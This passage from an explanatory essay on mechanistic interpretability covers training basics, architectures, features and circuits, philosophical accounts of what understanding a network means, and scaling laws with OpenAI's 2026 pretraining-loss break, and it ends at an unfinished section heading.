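# What it means to understand a neural network, and how far interpretability findings carry across architectures

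## Networks, training and the parts that researchers study

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of a photograph or codes for pieces of text, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each kind of object or a probability for each possible next word. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the fixed plan of the network's parts and connections, but they don't set the weights by hand. Instead, they train the network by running a fairly short program that adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the ones they want.

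Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers need only design a neural network's training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind the abilities it produces. Mechanisms are the internal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out these mechanisms by studying the inside of trained networks.

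### One neuron, and what training does to it

A network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list. These numbers are called activations, and the unit that produces each one is a neuron. In the image network that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinearity called the ReLU, which turns any negative total into zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer of weighted sums. The activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends.

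Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 0.5 and −1. Most networks also add a constant, which this example leaves out. For the inputs 3 and 1, the total is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5, and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. For the inputs 1 and 2, the total is −1.5, so the ReLU outputs zero.

Suppose the correct output for the inputs 3 and 1 is 1. The loss measures how wrong the neuron's output is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Gradient descent calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Here the slopes are −3 and −1, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss, and the same small change to the first weight has three times the effect. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.53 and −0.99, the output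 becomes 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.16. Training repeats this step many times.

A language model learns in the same way but with a different loss. It is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a language model that finished its main training in November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, at 46.1 million tokens per step, or about 390,000 steps.

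Neurons in current language models are slightly more complex than the one above. Many compute two weighted sums, apply a smooth nonlinear function to one of them, and multiply the results. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes this design. Such a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron can play a different role for each sign. Where this matters, each sign counts separately as a neuron pole.

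### Why two runs of the same code differ

Training usually starts from random weights, because neurons in a layer that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay copies of one another. For the Marin model, Dial gives the standard deviation of the starting weights as 0.5 divided by the square root of the model's width. At a width of 6,144, that is about 0.006, so every weight begins near zero.

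The order of the training data is usually random too. Each training step adjusts the weights using only one batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the weights left by the previous one, so changing the order changes how the weights develop. The program draws its random values from a generator that starts from a single number, the random seed. When researchers compare networks "of different seeds", they have normally trained them with the same code but different starting weights and a different data order.

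The two-weight neuron can fit its training example exactly with different weights, which can then give different outputs for other inputs. When the weights start at 0.5 and −1, gradient descent on the one training example ends at 0.65 and −0.95. When they start at 0.1 and 0.2, it ends at 0.25 and 0.25. Both final pairs give the target output of exactly 1 for the training inputs 3 and 1, so the loss is zero in both cases. But for the inputs 1 and 2, the first pair gives 0 and the second gives 0.75.

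A real network has to fit trillions of tokens rather than one example, which leaves much less freedom in the choice of weights, though we cannot calculate how much less from a toy example. Networks with different weights can also perform the same computation. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's outputs. Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore close to useless, and researchers need other units of analysis.

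### Where each kind of network keeps and moves information

Which tools a researcher can use depends on where an architecture holds information on its way from input to output.

Convolutional networks process images. Each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the same small grid of weights applies at every position, so a shape detector works anywhere in the image. In InceptionV1, the network Olah and colleagues studied, a 5-by-5 grid of weights links one early curve detector to a later one. Each detector produces a map with one number per position. Information passes up from layer to layer, moving only a short distance across the image at each step. This structure suits direct inspection because a researcher can print a grid of weights as a picture or collect the images that activate a neuron most.

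Most large language models are transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's embedding (its initial list of numbers) plus everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers consist of heads that run in parallel, and each head carries information from the streams of other tokens into the stream of the current one. MLP layers contain ordinary neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream, and work on one token at a time. In models that generate text, each position can draw only on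 itself and earlier positions.

A researcher can thus point to an exact place in a transformer, say layer 20 at the seventh token, and ask what is there. Attention heads also produce tables of how strongly each token drew on each other token, although Sharkey and colleagues cite research in which people drew wrong conclusions from such tables. Individual numbers in the residual stream mean little by themselves, because rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

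Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory, called the state, from each step to the next. State-space models are a recent family of recurrent networks, and the best known is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023). At each token, a layer multiplies the old state by one set of numbers and the input by another, then adds the results to get the new state. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the state's values. Mamba's innovation was to make some of these multipliers depend on the current token, so the model can keep relevant words and let irrelevant ones fade. The state stays the same size however long the text becomes, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the text because it stores something for every token it has read.

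A pure Mamba model has no attention tables to inspect. It has a residual stream, but the stream is local to each token, and the recurrent state carries information from earlier tokens. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tried to recover intermediate concepts from both places. These concepts are words needed to reach the answer that the model does not output. For order-of-operations problems in Mamba-2, their recovery score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 from the residual stream and 0.80 from the recurrent state. Reading only the residual stream, as researchers tend to do with transformers, would have missed much of this information.

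Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and add a router. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) describe how the router multiplies a token's activations by a weight matrix to get a score for each expert. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The Marin model has 384 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token, plus 2 that all tokens share. Herbst and colleagues call this design the dominant choice for scaling language models. Information still moves through attention and the residual stream, but what the model has learned is spread across experts, most of which are idle for any given token. Researchers who study one expert's neurons have to record which tokens reached that expert, and the router also needs explaining.

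Some models combine these designs. The online catalogue *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a small model from November 2026, Olala v1.0 Mini, that has 29 Mamba layers, 7 attention layers and a router that picks 6 of 256 experts.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input. A feature is one property that the network encodes, either in a single neuron or in a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves in a particular orientation, so "a curve at this angle" is a feature. "Feature" has no settled formal definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, or any property to which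 a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the third. The second would exclude properties that a network has discovered but people have not.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. For instance, Olah and colleagues trace a car detector back to the wheel and window detectors that feed it.

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. In the opening example of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a network learns to store five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart,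 so when one feature is on at full strength, a reading along its neighbour's direction shows 0.31 instead of zero. This false reading is called interference. It does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because two are then seldom active together and a nonlinearity can remove small false readings. Researchers still disagree about how far large trained models rely on superposition. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question, because features with no overlap also produce them if their directions are not aligned with individual neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

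If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original list from the few nonzero entries. Training reduces the reconstruction error. Each entry in the longer list is a candidate feature. *Do we understand how neural networks work?* by SE Gyges recounts the best-known example. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude. When they held it at a high value, the model talked about the bridge whether or not it made sense to.

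That last step was an intervention, which matters because a network may contain information it never uses. For example, a sparse autoencoder can produce an entry that is easy to describe in words but plays no part in the model's answer. Two kinds of experiment test whether a network uses a piece of information.

Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Wang and Reid, for example, removed up to ten directions at a time from a model's activations and counted how many of its correct answers stayed correct. For comparison, they also removed random directions.

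*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as replacing an activation during one run of a model with an activation saved from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the researcher saves the activation at layer 20 for the token "Tower". In the second, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome". In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but inserts the saved activation at layer 20, and the model predicts "Paris". The saved activation therefore carried enough information to change the predicted city. If the model had still predicted "Rome", that information would have been somewhere else. One patch on one pair of prompts proves little about any other, so in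 practice researchers test many layers, positions and prompts.

### The two questions

Anyone who has the weights of a trained network can read and change any number in it, which is more access than a biologist has to any brain. Even with this access, researchers first have to decide what would count as understanding the network. A person might be able to predict its outputs without knowing the steps that produce them, or know the steps of one small circuit and nothing about the rest.

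The other question is whether understanding one network helps researchers understand another with a different seed, size or architecture. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed a hopeful answer, which they called universality: networks that learn from similar data develop similar features and circuits. They described the claim as speculative. The value of much existing research depends on it, because most detailed studies so far concern transformers, often small ones, while the models people use are larger, newer and increasingly of mixed design.

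## What counts as understanding a network

People who say we understand neural networks and people who say nobody does can both be right, because "understanding" covers two kinds of knowledge. General understanding is knowledge of how networks learn and represent information, and it applies to many models. Detailed understanding is knowledge of what one trained model computes and how. An engineer may be able to use scaling laws to predict how much the loss will fall as models grow, without knowing how any of those models adds two numbers.

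In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging. It would predict coarse statistics, such as a network's performance, and deliberately leave out most of the detail. They compare this theory to physics, and compare mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of trained networks, to biology. Interpretability researchers describe the parts they find inside particular models, so far mostly in words rather than equations.

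Knowing how to build a network may not amount to understanding it. SE Gyges points out that nobody can read a language model's training code and work out what poem the model will write.

### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that this recipe is nonetheless the part we understand best. Their argument has three premises:

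1. Understanding something requires a compact description of it.
2. The code that trains a network is compact. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects.
3. Nobody can compress a trained network very far if it performs a broad range of tasks.

They conclude that we understand the recipe much better than the product, and they advise neuroscientists to concentrate on how brains develop and learn.

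Lillicrap and Kording use two games to illustrate what they mean by compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a list like this for Go. Any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve a player's game, and instructional books have largely failed to supply it. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with many abilities to be harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

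The demand for compactness has some merit, because a person can vary a short description and apply it to new problems. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also ties understanding to compression. Its example is a pendulum, where one equation and a starting position replace a long table of measurements. The paper adds that compression can't be sufficient, because a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

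It is less clear whether understanding a network requires a compact description. Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, imagine a network of 1,000 weights and a program of 10,000 lines. The program is longer, but we would still understand it better. They attribute this to how the program's levels fit together. A programmer can follow the code from single instructions up to the whole and say what a given mistake would break, whereas an engineer who makes a mistake in a network's architecture often can't say what it will break. I think they are right, if "compact" refers to total length.

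 As long as the answer to each separate question is short, a long but well-organised description can serve a limited human mind perfectly well.

The second premise holds for the training code but not for the data, which is also part of the recipe because the code can't train a network without it. The Marin model described earlier used 18 trillion tokens, or about 34 for each of its 535 billion weights, so the full recipe is larger than the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can communicate the data in a way that another person would grasp as a whole. They are therefore comparing only the code, the short part of the recipe, with the whole trained network.

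Short code can also work for reasons that nobody knows. Simon and colleagues write that engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error. Ierusalem and Senin base their rival criterion on this lack of explanation. They hold that we understand neural networks only if we can answer someone who claims that the best model for a task has 100 layers by saying that the best one has 101. They require a description to cover every level of the system, leave no surprises between one level and the next, and hold up against new facts. Theory already meets a small part of this demand. Simon and colleagues describe a way of scaling a network's settings that lets engineers tune the step size of gradient descent on a narrow network and reuse it in a much wider one.

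The criterion is a good test of general understanding but not of detailed understanding. Someone could name the best depth for a chess network without knowing why the trained network chose a particular move.

Some evidence for the third premise comes from distillation, in which researchers train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. The small networks were no more readable than the large ones. But the 100,000 figure only reflects what researchers had achieved by 2019, so a shorter description may still be possible, especially in a form other than weights.

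Their other, stronger reason is that much of the information a capable system needs is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them, but nobody could work this out from a general principle. A capable system therefore has to store many such facts. The way it stores them may still be simple, even if the facts themselves can't be compressed. The contents of a telephone directory can't be shortened much, but anyone can learn in a minute how to use it. If a network stores its facts in a similarly regular way, researchers could describe the storage briefly without listing the contents.

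Physics is the usual precedent for such higher-level descriptions. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure predict a good deal of its behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms in a gas are interchangeable and retain little of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They add, correctly, that no compact model could do the brain's work in a complicated environment. Similarly, a one-page account of how a network recognises dogs can't be used to recognise dogs, but we may still be able to learn from it what evidence the network relies on, which is what most people want to know when they ask how it works.

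So the argument rules out one kind of description, a short text that could replace the entire network. It doesn't settle how many parts of a network have short descriptions of their own, which is an empirical question. Researchers have found some, but the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

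### Marr's three levels, applied to addition

Researchers who speak of higher and lower levels are usually drawing on the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes to get from inputs to outputs. The implementation level covers which physical parts carry out those steps.

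Researchers found, for example, that language models appear to place numbers on a circle or helix and add them by rotation, as SE Gyges recounts. Suppose, to simplify, that the circle has ten positions, 36 degrees apart. Then 7 is a turn of 252 degrees and 8 is a turn of 288 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is a full circle plus 180 degrees. That lands on position 5, the last digit of 15. The helix adds a direction along which numbers increase, so 5 and 15 end up in different places.

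At the computational level, the model returns the sum of two numbers, because its training text contains sums and correct answers lower the loss. The algorithm represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. The implementation is the weights and neurons that produce and rotate the angles, and the chips that do the multiplication.

When a user asks such a model how it got its answer, its reply describes carrying digits, the method taught in school. Carrying and rotating produce the same sums, so they are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A researcher can't determine which algorithm the model uses from its correct answers or its own explanation.

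Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that we know essentially everything there is to know formally about a neural network's implementation. Researchers lack the connection from the implementation to higher levels of description. For example, they can have every weight in a file without knowing which weights perform the rotation.

The levels also constrain one another. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) examines how low-level practicalities restrict the algorithms a brain could use. The same reasoning applies to a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and so can't carry digits one column at a time through an arbitrarily long sum within a single pass. Pillow (2024) criticises Marr's framework for favouring the computational level over the other two. That bias would be a problem with language models, because "It predicts the next token" is a true description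 of the whole model at the computational level but gives almost no hint of the circle.

### What a microprocessor showed about complete data

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the methods of neuroscience can recover this kind of layered description. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I, because engineers already understand it at every level. Other researchers had reconstructed the chip's wiring from microscope photographs, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulation, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and could record or alter any of its 3,510 transistors.

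*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes the equivalent of brain lesions on a simulated microprocessor, in which each transistor was jammed in the "on" position, one at a time, to see whether three games still drew their first frame. In 1,560 cases all three games failed, in 200 cases two did, and in 186 cases only one did. The transistors that only one game needed perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happened to use while starting up. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

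The other methods fared little better:

- Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the examples had any direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical method for inferring which regions influence which others got some connections right. It also missed an obvious one, from the accumulator (which holds intermediate results) to the registers (small stores for numbers in use).
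- A method that summarises all the transistors' activity in six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

An engineering student would explain that the same chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from the registers to a unit that adds them. That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses produced anything like this hierarchy.

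Jonas and Kording already had all the recordings, so more would not have helped. They blame the experiments and the lack of theory. Each game used many functions of the chip at once, so they could learn little about what a part did from seeing a game fail when that part was broken. The lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. And if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

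Interpretability researchers use closely related methods. Ablating part of a network is like lesioning part of a brain. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, and *Understanding Large Language Models* describes it as essentially equivalent to an established technique for analysing brain scans. A neuron that tracks a property of the input may therefore have as little to do with that property as the transistors had to do with brightness.

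The study is a warning about particular methods rather than evidence that the task is impossible. Interpretability researchers can choose prompts that isolate one operation, and they can swap activations between runs, which Jonas and Kording did not try. But networks are harder to understand in another respect. People designed the 6502 out of modules, so it had a clear hierarchy to find, while a trained network may not have one.

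### Understanding a model and understanding the world through it

Scientists who train networks on medical records or weather data usually want to learn about disease or the weather. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can do so without understanding much about the network itself. She compares this to a simulation by Thomas Schelling in which two kinds of actor occupy a board and move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. We can learn this without knowing what programming language the simulation uses. Similarly, a climate scientist whose model computes factorials doesn't need to know which method the computer uses.

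Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, is what limits understanding. Schelling's simulation did not explain any actual city until researchers had evidence about why people there moved. She applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a network that was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical conditions. To learn why a medical indicator is associated with a disease, researchers need evidence about the disease more than a list of weights.

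Critics reply that a factorial is a poor comparison for a trained network, because a factorial has a one-line definition, so we know what the computer is computing even if we don't know how. No such definition exists for a network that reads handwritten digits. An image of 28 by 28 black or white pixels can take about 10²³⁶ forms, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. The critics also doubt that link uncertainty is a separate problem. One model for hospital admissions predicted well overall but made harmful errors for a subset of patients because it relied on misleading correlations. To find out whether a network's success depends on such correlations, researchers need knowledge about the network itself, specifically which features it uses.

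Much of this dispute depends on how strong a sense of "understanding" is meant. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart distinguishes objectual understanding, a grasp of a subject and the connections within it, from explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is so. A network that reveals new correlations can improve objectual understanding. Explanatory understanding, for Beisbart, requires a broadly correct explanation that the person accepts with good reason and can use to draw inferences. A network's successful prediction can provide that explanation only if the network contains one, and scientists typically don't know whether it does.

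This position seems better when the goal is explanation, though it doesn't refute Sullivan's point about weaker forms of understanding. She has since moved some way towards her critics, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when errors would be more harmful, scientists need more transparency inside the model as well as better evidence outside it.

The same distinction applies to understanding the network itself. A researcher who knows which layers are active during arithmetic and which neurons tend to fire together has some objectual understanding of the model, but would need to know more to explain why it answered 15.

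### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation by four properties. It concerns the neural network itself rather than the larger software system around it. It refers to things that are really in the network rather than convenient fictions. It traces the causes step by step from input to output without gaps, and an experiment could prove it wrong.

They then distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. Over some stated range of inputs, the activations the explanation predicts at each layer should be close to the model's actual ones. An explanation of the adding model in terms of carried digits could match all of the model's outputs and would still not be explanatorily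 faithful.

They set a similarly strict standard for representations. A pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and intervening on the pattern can make the model process an input as if it had the property when it does not. The brightness-tracking transistors would meet the first condition, but that would not show that they meet the other two.

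This definition has two limits. Many AI products now combine a model with tools, memory and repeated calls to the model, so a complete account of the network would leave some of their behaviour unexplained. The definition also assumes that there is something intelligible to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. Crook and Kästner point out in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that training produces a working network without an explanation, and that reverse engineering may supply one, but it may be very complicated.

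### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to put to anyone who claims to understand a network:

1. Can they predict what it will do on new inputs without running it?
2. Can they say what an intervention will do before anyone carries it out?
3. Can they give an account that is much shorter than the network and still supports such answers?
4. Can they say why it produced this output rather than that one?

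The ban on running the network comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. By his criterion, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) applies this criterion to models of the brain. Crook and Kästner also count rough prediction as a mark of understanding, along with the ability to intervene and to answer a wide range of questions. The compression test keeps the sound part of Lillicrap and Kording's first premise, and its second half excludes the zip file.

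The last test is whether a person can explain slightly different cases. Beisbart cites a list of abilities by the philosopher Hills, who holds that a person who understands why something happened can also work out what would have followed if the causes had been slightly different. They can also work out what the right explanation would have been for a slightly different result. For the model that completed a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome", a person passes if they can say what would have had to differ inside the model for it to answer "Paris", and how the later layers would have turned that difference into another word.

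The tests for detailed understanding apply to one trained model, and the interventions change its activations or weights. General understanding is tested on a whole class of networks, where the interventions change the recipe. Someone who had it could say before training how well a network will do, what doubling its depth will change, and why one design will beat another. Ierusalem and Senin's 101 layers would be an extreme case.

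People pass these tests by degrees. A person may predict a model well on arithmetic and badly on poetry, so any claim to understand it should state which inputs it covers and how precise it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that the required precision depends on the purpose, since guaranteeing that a model is safe takes a more exact explanation than steering it roughly. Researchers have proposed numerical measures of how complete an explanation is, which matter most for single trained models.

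### Three hard cases

Suppose a person has all the weights of a model and can run it. They can find out exactly what it does on any input and what any intervention changes. But they find out by running it, so they fail the first two tests. Chirimuuta discusses the same situation in physics and neuroscience. A perfect oracle would not count as a scientific theory, and the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli would hesitate to say that we understand how behaviour arises from the brain if we could predict it only by running a full simulation. If asked why the model answered "Rome" rather than "Paris", the person with the weights can produce a record of billions of multiplications, which is no shorter than the computation it is meant to explain. Interpretability researchers start from the same position, which is an excellent one because they can check any explanation that anyone proposes.

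A person who knows only the training code has the opposite strengths. They have a little general understanding of the network but no detailed understanding. Their description is very short, and it supports some predictions. They know that the model will output probabilities for the next token. They can also predict the effects of some changes to the training code, for instance that neurons in a layer will stay identical if they start with identical weights. With a theory of training they could predict much more. But they can say almost nothing specific about the finished model. They don't know where it stores the location of the Colosseum, so they can't say which activation to change, and their only answer to the "Rome" question is that the training text probably contained that fact. That explains why the model developed some mechanism for the right answer, but not which one.

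The giant lookup table lists every possible input with the network's output beside it. For the small black-and-white images above, it would need about 10²³⁶ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It matches the network's behaviour perfectly but fails as an explanation, because it compresses nothing and has no intermediate steps, so we can't use it to predict what an ablation would do. Sullivan discusses a similar case, a black box for which we know only the inputs and outputs, and judges that it offers very limited understanding unless we already know what function it computes.

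The verdict changes if the table itself is the machine we want to understand. Its mechanism is completely clear, because it just finds the row that matches the input and returns the entry. Changing one entry changes only that answer. The table answered "Rome" rather than "Paris" because that row contains "Rome", and there is nothing more to explain inside the machine. But if the entries follow no pattern, nobody could predict an entry they had not read or shorten the list. A person can therefore understand a mechanism fully and still fail the tests of prediction and compression, because the contents are arbitrary.

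Real networks probably fall somewhere between the table and the adding circle. They must store many arbitrary facts, as Lillicrap and Kording's balloons suggest, but they also contain procedures that cover far more cases than anyone could list. Researchers can reasonably demand that an explanation of a procedure pass all four tests. For the facts, they can expect at most a short account of how the network stores and retrieves them.

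## What is known in general about how networks learn

General understanding has advanced furthest on the loss. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted one formula, called a scaling law, to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

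N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite text, since no one can predict every next word with certainty. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

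The best-known model from that project, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.083 and its text penalty is 0.163, which added to 1.69 give a predicted loss of about 1.94. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of one in seven. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens, and needed a similar amount of computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, so Chinchilla should do better with a quarter of the weights, and it did. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them.

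The formula predicts total loss better than it explains where the loss comes from. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refits the formula to data recovered from a chart. The new constants predict a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original prediction. But E rises to 1.82 and the text penalty falls by more than half, to 0.075, so neither value of E should be treated as a measurement of how unpredictable language is.

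### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

With fixed constants, the formula implies diminishing returns. If a developer starts from Chinchilla and doubles both the number of weights and the number of training tokens every year, the loss falls by 0.046 in the first year, 0.038 in the second and 0.030 in the third.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pretraining loss, which the post calls log-perplexity. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Pachocki describes this stage as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor, because a computer needs fewer bits to store the next token when the model assigns it a higher probability.

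overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76, or 1.1 bits per token, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These numbers can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because OpenAI measured them on its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.

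*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, compares the losses of 13 models on the same code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Two straight lines fit the points, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

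The chart plots loss against release date, while the scaling law relates loss to size and data, so the break does not refute the law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would test the law. The break does undermine the habit of extrapolating past trends in loss as if the law's constants were fixed. Those constants describe one training recipe (one mixture of data, one architecture and one way of running gradient descent), and engineers keep changing the recipe.

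Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much better data and better model recipes each improve training. They trained models on many combinations of the public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better data had made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. They compared the models by benchmark scores, since loss on a fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Their experiments were also small. As Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so a scaling law fitted to small runs can misjudge a new recipe at full size.

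Writing on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, OpenAI's nearly flat loss before 2026 needs explaining as much as the steep fall that followed. A comparison with Anthropic gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

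Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the set of test code is small. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so such a change can shift the loss per token even if the model is no better or worse. Mowshowitz still doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which seems reasonable because the token change came almost two years before the break.

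Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss is not enough to tell what the model will be able to do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on that stage at all. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that even among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a given pretraining loss rises about half as fast as the best such models improve overall. According to Techkoll, two indexes that combine many capability tests show no break in early 2026. METR's tentative explanation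 is that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, which pretraining loss does not capture.

The formula also doesn't include particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Wide networks that keep their first features

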